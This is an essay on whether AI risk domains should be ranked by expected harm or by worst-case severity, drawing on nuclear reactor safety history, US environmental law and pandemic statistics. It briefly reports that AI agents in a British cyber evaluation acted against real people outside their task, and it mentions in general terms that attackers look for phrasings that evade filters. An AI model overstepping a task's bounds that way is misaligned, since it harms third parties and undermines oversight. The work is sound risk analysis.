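# Expected harm or worst-case severity: how to rank the risks of AI

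## Two ways to rank risks and when they disagree

People rank risks so that, with limited time and money, they know which possible harms to examine first. In AI safety, they rank risk domains, which are classes of harm that evaluators test for as a unit, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation, or loss of control over AI systems. People mostly use one of two rules. One ranks domains by expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times its damage, added up over all outcomes and usually stated per year. The other ranks them by worst-case severity, which is the damage from the worst outcome that people judge plausible, whatever its probability. The two rules often put the same domain first, but they give different rankings when the most damaging outcomes are also by far the least probable. For AI, nobody has a long record to estimate the probabilities from.

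### Who does the ranking

The companies that build the most capable AI models are the first to choose which harms to watch for, and twelve of them have published safety policies that name those harms. Governments also run tests. Britain does so through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, and the United States through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside evaluators that will examine the company's models and safeguards on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

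No organization can test for every AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that collected 1,725 documented risks and sorted most of them into 24 subdomains. A good test for a single subdomain can take months to make. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which it measures how well AI models attack computers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Running the test cost little by comparison, with a median of $168 a run for one model and $429 for the other, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

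So the shortage, at least in cybersecurity, is of people who can build tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes realistic evaluations as slow and costly, especially when they need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power. It adds that in fields close to national security the tests can themselves pose a security risk. Tests also become less useful once they circulate widely, because models learn them. A Scale AI executive gave this reason in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* for keeping the questions out of circulation in a 600-question chemistry test the company built with the American centre.

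AISI's capacity to test models can shrink without warning. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) did not announce until 1 October that most evaluation could resume. AISI's access to models before release is also uncertain because it depends on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter in which AISI reported that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. There is also more to test, because some risks now arise while a company is still developing a model, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes.

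In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared twelve AI companies' safety policies. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons. Ten name cyberattacks as a threat, and another, Cohere's, covers malware. Six cover automated AI research, meaning AI systems that speed up the development of further AI systems. Only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, list manipulation. These counts are as of December 2025. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, and Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising its own (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

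The companies rarely explain how they arrived at these lists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the same twelve policies and found that nine monitor two to four domains, mostly without giving reasons for including some risks and leaving out others. No company publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified. The reviewers read only the published policies, so companies may have scores they haven't published. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, similarly criticize testing across the field as selective and often based on unwritten assumptions about priorities.

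Cohere, one of the few that give a reason, leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI systems because it considers research into their likelihood still immature. Given the same gap in knowledge, someone who ranks by worst case would rely on severity instead, and might well put self-replication near the top.

### What each rule needs to know

Calculating expected harm requires estimates of both probability and damage, which engineers in older industries already make. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers do something similar and sort their systems into tiers by expected harm. They accept that the error bars would be too wide for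 some risks. For those, they propose that developers use representative scenarios, or capabilities alone if scenarios also fail.

Most AI testing currently measures capabilities. A capability evaluation shows what a system can do, such as how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had (its "uplift"). It does not show how many people will try, or how many of them will be caught. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers treat capability as a stand-in for risk, so their thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. In that respect, whatever the companies intend, current practice is closer to ranking risks by worst-case severity than by expected harm.

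Ranking risks by worst-case severity requires only an estimate of damage, not of probability, which is a large part of its appeal. But someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible, because a person with enough imagination can connect almost any technology to a disaster. Government planners often use a "reasonable worst case", a scenario at the severe end of what is plausible. They choose it after discarding the most unlikely variants, so they still use probability as a cut-off.

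Both rules also need a common unit of harm. Counting deaths works for pandemics but not for ransomware, where most of the damage is financial. Economists convert between deaths and dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in American practice. This value reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, a cyberattack that costs $50 billion counts as much as 5,000 deaths. People who reject the conversion have to keep separate lists for lives and money, so they cannot say whether a domain on one list outranks a domain on the other.

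A further complication is that harm in some domains has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total or average harm. The tail exponent, α, measures how fast probability falls as events grow: an event at least ten times as large is 10^α times less likely. With α at 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, and small and medium-sized events cause most of the harm. With α at 1, they are ten times rarer, so each tenfold step in size adds the same amount to expected harm. At 1 or below, the theoretical average is therefore infinite unless something caps the harm, such as the size of the human population. Expected harm in such a domain depends mainly on the largest events, so it comes close to measuring the same thing as worst-case severity. Estimating α from real events is hard, as the history of pandemics shows.

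### Three invented domains

Suppose a team has to rank three domains, with figures made up for the purpose. Domain A kills 20,000 people a year in separate incidents, one death in each. Domain B has a 1 per cent chance each year of an event that kills one million people. Domain C has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that kills a billion. The expected deaths per year are:

- A: 20,000 × 1 = 20,000
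- B: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- C: 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000

The order is A, B, C by expected harm and C, B, A by worst case. The event in C is a thousand times as deadly as the event in B but ten thousand times less likely, so its expected harm is a tenth as large. If it were only a hundred times less likely, C would rank above B under both rules. For any two single events, the rules disagree when the more harmful event is less likely by a larger factor than it is more harmful, and otherwise they agree.

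Many people feel that a million deaths at once are worse than a million deaths scattered over the years. This attitude is catastrophe aversion: counting one event with many deaths as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many events. One argument for it is that a large enough event also destroys the hospitals and governments that would help the survivors. The obvious reply is that each victim loses the same life either way. A simple formula lets a team choose how averse to be. Give each possible event the weight

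probability × deaths^a

and add the weights up within each domain. With a = 1 the result is ordinary expected deaths. With a above 1, large events gain weight. For A nothing changes, because each incident kills one person and 1 to any power is 1. For B and C the sums at a = 1.2 are:

- B: 0.01 × 1,000,000^1.2 = 10^−2 × 10^7.2 = 10^5.2, or about 158,000
- C: 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000^1.2 = 10^−6 × 10^10.8 = 10^4.8, or about 63,000

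At a = 1.5 they are:

- B: 10^−2 × 10^9 = 10^7, or 10 million
- C: 10^−6 × 10^13.5 = 10^7.5, or about 32 million

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (expected deaths) | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | A, B, C |
| a = 1.2 | 20,000 | 158,000 | 63,000 | B, C, A |
| a = 1.5 | 20,000 | 10 million | 32 million | C, B, A |
| Deaths in the worst single event | 1 | 1 million | 1 billion | C, B, A |

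Very little aversion is enough to move A out of first place. B overtakes A at an exponent of about 1.05 and C overtakes A at about 1.14, but C passes B only at 1.33. Before choosing an exponent, a team should look at what it implies for a single event. At 1.2, one event that kills a million people counts as much as 16 million separate deaths. At 1.5, it counts as much as a billion, which few people would defend if they heard it put that way. The worst-case order therefore requires an aversion much stronger than the ordinary feeling that disasters are worse than their death tolls.

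Rating scales can distort a ranking in the other direction. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example of a risk rated from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), where the five levels have probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The average severity is 2.55, and the catastrophic level contributes 0.25 of it, about a tenth. If each level stood for a hundred times as many deaths as the level below, the same 5 per cent chance would account for 97 per cent of the expected deaths. Averaging the ratings therefore has a similar effect to raising the number of deaths to a power well below 1 before averaging, even though the result looks like expected harm.

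### When the probability is a guess

The order A, B, C also depends on C's yearly probability, which nobody could check. C overtakes A once that probability passes 2 in 100,000, because its expected toll then exceeds 20,000 (0.00002 × 1,000,000,000). That is twenty times the original figure of one in a million. The data would not soon reveal an error of that size here, as they would in most fields. The chance of a century without the event is 99.99 per cent at one in a million and 99.8 per cent at 2 in 100,000. Even ten thousand years without it would be unremarkable at either rate, with chances of 99 and 82 per cent. The record of a technology a few years old is far too short to tell the two rates apart.

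Wisakanto and colleagues respond to this difficulty by replacing single figures with coarse bands, for example one for each order of magnitude of likelihood and severity. This is more honest about the uncertainty, but it does not settle the order. If the team puts C's probability between one in a million and one in 100,000, the expected toll is between 1,000 and 10,000, and C stays below A. If the team puts the probability one band higher, the expected toll is between 10,000 and 100,000, and C may well come first.

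Accounting for doubt about the probability can also lead people who rank by expected harm to the same priorities as people who rank by worst case. Suppose the team is 95 per cent confident that C's yearly probability is one in a million, but allows a 5 per cent chance that it has misunderstood the problem and the true figure is one in a thousand. The average, weighted by confidence, is about 5 in 100,000, which gives 51,000 expected deaths a year. C now leads the list, and nearly all of its score comes from the possibility that the team is wrong. But the 5 per cent is itself a guess, and a team could move C up or down the list by adjusting it.

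### Rules between the two poles

Few institutions use either rule in its pure form. Several compromises are available, and the three domains show how they behave.

Maximin, the rule closest to pure worst-case ranking, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the team can test only one domain, and that a test eliminates the danger there. The worst remaining outcome is a billion deaths if the team tests A or B, and B's one million if it tests C. Under maximin, the team should therefore test C, even if C's probability were one in a trillion.

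A team can instead rank risks by the average harm in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk, and Ziosi and colleagues list it among the ways to quantify risk. In the worst 1 per cent of years, A still averages about 20,000 deaths. B averages one million, because its event happens in all of those years. C averages 100,000, because its event happens in only one ten-thousandth of them. The order is B, C, A. If the team looks at the worst 5 per cent of years, B drops to 200,000 and C to 20,000, level with A. If it looks at the worst 0.01 per cent, C rises to 10 million and passes B. The choice of percentage affects the ranking much as the exponent did above, but it is easier to explain to a minister.

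A third compromise sets a minimum severity and ranks the risks that meet it by likelihood. With a floor of 100,000 deaths in a single event, B ranks above C and A is excluded, even though A has the highest expected toll. The rule is simple and avoids multiplying tiny probabilities by huge damages, but the ranking depends heavily on the floor. In MIT FutureTech's example, the chance of harm at level 3 or above is 50 per cent, while the chance of harm at level 5 is 5 per cent, so the same risk can look common or rare depending on where the floor is set.

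The reasonable worst case approach reverses those steps by first discarding improbable risks and then ranking the rest by severity. If planners discard every risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, they drop C and rank B first. If they had estimated C's probability at 2 in 100,000, they would have kept C and ranked it first. The ranking again depends on the same factor of twenty in C's probability, which planners cannot observe.

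General standards for risk management are closer to the expected-harm approach. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. They also cite NIST's AI risk framework to explain that organisations have to rank risks because resources are limited and some risks are more severe than others.

### What a ranking is for

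A testing team can use a ranking to decide which domain to look at next, but the ranking alone is not enough to decide how much to spend there. Saeri and colleagues interpret ISO 31000 as also setting mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm, but proportional spending makes sense only if a dollar removes the same share of the harm in every domain. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on older work on risk scoring, warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare domains or allocate resources.

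Ranking risks by expected deaths leaves out how much harm the next test would prevent. Suppose a new test in A would lead to fixes that cut the yearly toll by 0.1 per cent, because most of the harm comes from products already in use. That would save 20 lives a year. Suppose a new test in C would lead to a safeguard that cuts the probability of the event by a tenth. That would save 100 lives a year in expectation, five times as many, even though C ranks last by expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the two tests are worth $200 million and $1 billion a year, and a funder would have to compare those sums with the cost of each test and its fixes or safeguard.

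## Reactor accidents and the American worst-case rule

American nuclear regulators began with worst cases and took about thirty years to move towards expected harm. Federal environmental law went the other way in 1978, when the government began requiring agencies to describe the worst case if they lacked important information about a project's effects. It dropped the requirement in 1986. The rule reflected possibilistic thinking, which starts from what could happen and how bad it would be rather than how likely it is. Sociologists disagree about this kind of reasoning, and their arguments can be tested against both histories.

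### A worst case without a probability

In 1957 Congress was drafting a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how much damage one could do. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, answered in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated the effects of the worst accident they could construct for a typical reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts. In that accident, the reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, and then the emergency cooling system and the containment building both fail (Wellock, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, 2021). The analysts estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also lists 43,000 injuries.

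The AEC polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), though it admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. At that rate, the expected toll is 0.0034 deaths per reactor-year, or about one death every three years from a hundred reactors. The public remembered the worst-case toll of 3,400 deaths, and Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

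In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, and the results were worse because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC tried to put these figures in context with better estimates of how likely an accident was. A contractor working from sparse operating data concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgment, ran from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion, which is too much to rank risks by expected harm. The AEC's staff found the estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until it was threatened with a lawsuit in 1973.

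Without probabilities, the AEC relied on engineering rules. It chose a set of severe accidents, required every plant to withstand them with a margin, and placed several barriers between the fuel and the public, the last of which was the containment building. This was a worst-case rule with a cut-off, because the AEC treated anything beyond the chosen accidents as not credible. In 1966, experts reviewing two planned plants realised that the molten core of a large reactor might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the worst accident would do the public no harm as long as containment held in every case. After 1966, the industry had to argue instead that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about.

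That argument depended on probability estimates, and the early ones were poor. One dispute was over the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, had allowed for faults that disable all the backup parts at once. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

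### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, disliked the arbitrary division between credible accidents and all the others. In 1967 he proposed a graph with the size of a radioactive release along one axis and its frequency along the other. He drew a line across it, and a reactor was acceptable if all its possible accidents fell below the line. With this test, regulators had to show that a large release was rare enough for its size, rather than declare it impossible.

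The slope of such a line reflects an attitude to catastrophe. It is neutral if a release ten times as large may happen a tenth as often. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he drew his line so that large releases had to be rarer than this. If a release ten times as large has to be 32 times rarer, size gets the same weight as it would with an exponent of 1.5 in the formula for catastrophe aversion, because 10^1.5 is about 32. Farmer's approach has a gap, because a plant could have a hundred different ways to fail, each just below the line, with a combined frequency far above it.

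General Electric's Ian Wall soon built the line into a method for choosing reactor sites, and Beattie (1975) calculated that a reactor that stayed within it would pose a negligible risk even to the most exposed person nearby. But showing that a reactor stayed within the line required an estimate of how often each accident would happen.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC commissioned that estimate in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agency had mixed motives. Wellock, drawing on a staff member's notebook, records that the AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, a commissioner, joked that he would oppose it if it showed a single death. Sixty people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator,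 published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400.

No American commercial plant had ever had a serious release, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk by counting past accidents. Instead, it worked out how smaller failures could combine into an accident. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree works backwards from one failed system to the pumps, valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could have caused the failure. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and by combining those rates the team could estimate how often a serious release would occur.

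A made-up example shows how the arithmetic works and how much it depends on failures being independent. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But suppose a single maintenance error also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts. The core then melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years, eleven times as often, although each pump is almost as reliable as before.

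The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Most melts would kill nobody, because the containment would hold back or delay the release. To estimate the harm from the rest, the study modelled 140,000 combinations of release, weather and nearby population.

| Deaths soon after the accident | Chance per reactor-year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
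|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3,300, the largest calculated | about 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10 million |

The largest toll is almost the same as the 3,400 deaths estimated in 1957, but Rasmussen's team gave it a probability, which changes its importance. Multiplying each toll by its chance per reactor-year gives an expected harm of roughly 3.3, 10, 10 and 3.3 millionths of a death. Accidents in the middle of the range contribute most to expected harm, but anyone ranking by worst case would have studied the last row.

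The study also compared reactors with everyday dangers. It estimated that each of the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site had a one in 5 billion chance of dying from a reactor accident in a given year. That is 0.003 expected deaths a year from 100 reactors, compared with 4,200 from car accidents among the same people. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five and its consequences by a factor of four. If both were too low by those factors, the expected toll from reactors would still be only 0.06 deaths a year.

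The choice of which harm to count mattered more than those margins. The comparison covered only people who would die soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the study, the team estimated that an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Over thirty years, that would be about 5,100 cancers. If most were fatal, this one class of accident would add about half a death a year across 100 reactors, more than a hundred times the published figure. Reactors would still rank below cars because the gap is so wide, but counting these deaths might have changed the order in a closer comparison.

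### The review, the accident and the safety goals

Critics attacked the study's data and calculations, and especially its comparison of well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with very uncertain ones. The NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. In January 1979 the NRC accepted the advice, which *TMI-2 Reports Summary* reproduces, that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically. The group still considered fault trees and event trees the best available tools where adequate data existed.

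Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. The official inquiry found that the release would cause either no cancers or too few to detect. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years. The chance of a melt in 1,000 reactor-years is about 5 per cent if the rate is one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and 39 per cent if it is one per 2,000. One accident is not enough to show which rate was right, but it fits the review group's suspicion that the true margin of error was much wider than a factor of five.

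The AEC had approved the study expecting Rasmussen to confirm the usual guess that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million, but he found a rate fifty times higher. He also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared faults, rather than from the giant pipe break or burst vessel that had preoccupied designers. The accident at Three Mile Island, which began with a small leak and human error, vindicated that finding. General Electric had warned in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps, but the AEC had not acted on the warning. For anyone deciding what to test first, the most useful lesson of this history is that attention to the largest accident had drawn effort away from more likely causes of a meltdown.

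In August 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that put the probabilistic approach into policy. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. A parallel goal set the same percentage for cancer. The Reactor Safety Study had put the yearly risk of death from all accidents at one in 1,600, so the first goal allows about one in 1.6 million. The goals give no extra weight to catastrophes, but the NRC also proposed, for further study, a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, which would limit the worst events directly.

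Engineering rules remain in use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares the nuclear industry with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. The probabilities still draw objections. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts that probability matters as much as consequences but argues that plant operators' calculations rest on assumptions that operating experience contradicts. Its evidence includes the design and construction errors that operators have reported to the NRC.

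### The worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The AEC left its most severe class of accident out of these statements because it did not consider an accident with a probability of one in 100 million credible. In 1973 the President's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees impact statements, told the AEC that it should explain publicly why it thought so.

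In 1978 the council wrote a general rule for such gaps. It applied when an agency lacked important information about a project's possible harm and could not get it, because the cost was exorbitant or no method existed. The agency then had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable that case was.

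In guidance issued in 1981, the council said the rule was meant to tell the public what a decision might lead to and to make agencies think about those consequences when they act despite gaps in the science. The rule also encouraged research, since an agency that could fill the gap at reasonable cost did not have to write a worst-case analysis. The courts enforced the rule firmly. In Sierra Club v. Sigler (1983), a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay. That year another appeals court required the Bureau of Land Management to analyse the possibility that its forest herbicides caused cancer, although the bureau considered them safe.

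Agencies complained that the task had no end. Whatever disaster they described, a critic could make it worse by adding another failure, and the court could order them to analyze the worse version. The council came to agree that the rule pushed agencies into speculation and distorted decisions by giving too much space to remote harms, when the public needed to read about the consequences that mattered most to the decision. *Nightmare Scenario* (Evans 2012) supports the change for a different reason, that such discussions apparently provoke overreactions. The council's stated objection was more to how agencies had to reason than to how the public would react.

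The problem of the endless worst case also arises outside the law. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change raised the top of its range for warming by 2100 from 3.5 to 5.8 degrees without much new science. The increase seems to have come from combining a new scenario for very high emissions with the existing high estimate of how strongly the climate responds. The panel gave no probabilities for its emissions scenarios, so readers could not tell how unlikely the combination was.

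The council's replacement rule took effect in 1986. An agency that lacked information now had to say so, explain why the missing information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely harm by methods that scientists generally accept. It still had to cover catastrophes of low probability, provided that credible evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture. Government planners who use a reasonable worst case discard scenarios that are too improbable, but the 1986 rule let an agency discard a scenario only when the evidence for it was too weak. An agency therefore had to analyse a one-in-a-million disaster with a well-understood mechanism, but could leave out a vaguer danger even if its true probability was higher.

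The best argument for the older rule is that, under the new wording, an agency that had done no research could say less about catastrophe because it had little credible evidence of one. The new rule partly addressed this by requiring the agency to admit the gap, and the agency still had to obtain the missing information if the cost was not exorbitant.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The missing information concerned mule deer, because the state's game department feared that the resort and the development around it could more than halve the local herd. An appeals court had demanded a worst-case analysis even though the Council on Environmental Quality had withdrawn the rule, reasoning that the rule had only written down what the act already required. The justices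 unanimously disagreed, finding no such requirement in the act or in the court decisions before 1978. They deferred to the council because it had changed its rule in response to considered criticism. The Court decided only that the government could drop the requirement, not that worst-case analysis is a bad idea. In 2025 the council withdrew all of its regulations under the act.

### Clarke and Furedi

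Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, defends this kind of reasoning in *Possibilistic thinking*. He argues that disasters, particularly large ones, do not form a meaningful distribution resembling a normal curve, so definitions of rational thought based on probability work badly for them. He proposes possibilistic thinking as a complement to probabilistic thinking, one that puts consequences first without ignoring likelihood. Individuals and organisations already reason this way, he says, often without recognising it, and he suggests conceptual tools to make the reasoning more disciplined. In his book *Worst Cases* (2006), he recommends the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has established its probability. He values it mainly as a way to make policymakers think about unexpected interactions and unintended consequences.

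Frank Furedi, a British sociologist, argues in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* that the discipline fails in practice because people who ask what could possibly go wrong soon treat the answer as what is likely to happen. If nobody can measure a threat, he says, those warning of it present the lack of evidence as a sign of how dangerous it is and demand action before anyone can investigate. He finds the same reasoning in a Greenpeace paper on precaution and in the American case for invading Iraq. He also argues that people who declare a danger unknowable give up the understanding they would need to counter it.

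One of his main examples is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because they would read the year as 1900. British and American officials described the problem in dramatic terms, and some writers predicted global collapse. The example is weaker than it looks because programmers spent years repairing the affected systems beforehand, so the lack of major failures could mean either that the alarm was foolish or that the repairs worked.

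Clarke is right about the early years of reactor history. In 1965 the AEC had probability estimates that differed by a factor of trillions, and it could defend only its consequence figures. The history also supports his observation that risks look safe when people imagine the future in terms of probabilities. Some in the industry asked why anyone should study consequences if the probabilities were low, and an industry body called research into extreme accidents unnecessary because nobody would permit a major meltdown. The prospect of having to publish the update's figure of 45,000 deaths helped persuade the AEC's commissioners to let Rasmussen's study go ahead in full.

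Clarke's statistical argument is less convincing, because statisticians can work with heavy-tailed distributions, even though these do not resemble a normal curve. Reactors posed a different problem because nobody had any accidents to count, so Rasmussen's team counted failures of pumps and valves instead.

Furedi's complaint fits WASH-740 well, since people repeated its death toll for nearly two decades without the probability. Evans goes further and blames the alarm after Three Mile Island for a thirty-year halt in new American plants, and for the greater harm from the coal and oil plants built in their place. He overstates the case, since utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident and dozens already under construction opened after it. Furedi's confidence that people can calculate and manage probabilities also needs qualifying. The probability General Electric calculated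 was absurd. The Reactor Safety Study was far better but still overstated its precision.

Fault tree analysis worked because it combined possibilistic and probabilistic thinking. The analyst first asks how a system could fail, then adds the probabilities. The 1986 environmental rule follows a similar order, admitting catastrophes and then requiring evidence. Ha-Duong describes a more formal way to keep possibility and probability apart. In the mathematical theory of possibility, an event's possibility level sets only an upper limit on its probability, which could be as low as zero. The contractor's figure of "no more likely than one in 500 years" was a limit of this kind. Combined with 45,000 deaths, it allows anything from zero to 90 expected deaths per reactor-year. That range justifies neither reassurance nor panic, but it shows how valuable a better estimate would be.

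### Fault trees for AI

Several groups now propose the same methods for AI. Touzet and colleagues want developers to map each path from a hazard to a harm, estimate the likelihood and damage along it, and submit the results to independent audit. Regulators would then compare the totals with limits set in advance. Like Ziosi and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues object to treating capability as a stand-in for risk. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, which introduces the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, argues that probabilistic assessment also makes assessors write down their assumptions and account for the possibility that safeguards fail.

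AI models have no equivalent of a pump or valve with a known failure rate. Rasmussen's team could look up how often a valve sticks because engineers had designed the valve for one purpose and thousands of similar ones were in use. As Touzet and colleagues explain, developers train an AI model rather than assembling it from parts with known functions, so they have no complete blueprint to break down into components. There is also little history of AI accidents. Assessors therefore have to ask experts for many of the probabilities. The page on Wisakanto and colleagues' method lists these limitations: the experts' judgments may be inconsistent, new models can quickly make an assessment out of date, and the method may miss dangers nobody has thought of.

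Rasmussen's team had another advantage over AI assessors. It knew from physics that a large radioactive release could happen only if the fuel melted. Thousands of paths led through that one event, so the team could search backwards from it, though it could not prove that it had found them all. Nobody has identified a comparable step that the harms of AI as a whole must pass through. A single domain may have one, such as obtaining a dangerous virus, and a fault tree is more likely to be useful there.

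Some AI components do have failure rates that developers can measure, such as how often a filter lets through a dangerous request in a test. But unlike a valve that wears out, a filter faces attackers who search for requests it misses, so it may fail far more often in an attack than in the test. Safeguards can also share weaknesses, as the two pumps did in the example above. If one way of phrasing a request gets past both the filter and the model's own training to refuse, multiplying their separate failure rates gives much too low an estimate of the chance that both fail.

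The reactor study was most successful at ranking the ways one kind of plant could fail, where the same data and assumptions applied to every path and many errors affected all of them alike. It was least successful at comparing reactors with other dangers, where it set a precise-looking estimate of uncertain quality beside a count of actual deaths. Ranking cyberattacks against biological attacks is a comparison of the second kind, and the gap between the estimates will rarely be as wide as the one between reactors and cars, so errors could more easily reverse the ranking.

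## Pandemic deaths through history

Historians have recorded deaths from epidemics for about 2,500 years, whereas Rasmussen's team had no reactor disasters to count. An analyst can use this record to estimate how often large epidemics occur and how much of the total harm they cause, but the tail exponent, α, remains uncertain.

### From 72 epidemics to a tail exponent

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death estimates for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The mean toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000, because a few epidemics caused most of the deaths. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for nearly two-fifths of the deaths in the data, and without it the mean would be about 3 million.

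With most kinds of data, the largest observation's share of the total shrinks towards zero as more observations come in, and the average stabilises. Cirillo and Taleb plotted this share for epidemics and found that it did not shrink towards zero. A statistician would expect this if α were 1 or below and the theoretical mean were infinite.

Because the world population caps the real toll, the two authors set an upper limit of 7.7 billion deaths, the number of people alive in 2020, and converted each toll Y into a substitute value Z:

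Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here H is the world population and L is the smallest death toll that counts. The formula hardly changes tolls of the size history has recorded. For example, it raises the Black Death's toll from 137.5 million to about 138.7 million. But it would convert a toll of 7 billion to about 18.5 billion, and the death of everybody to infinity. The converted values have no upper limit, so the standard mathematics of extreme events applies to them.

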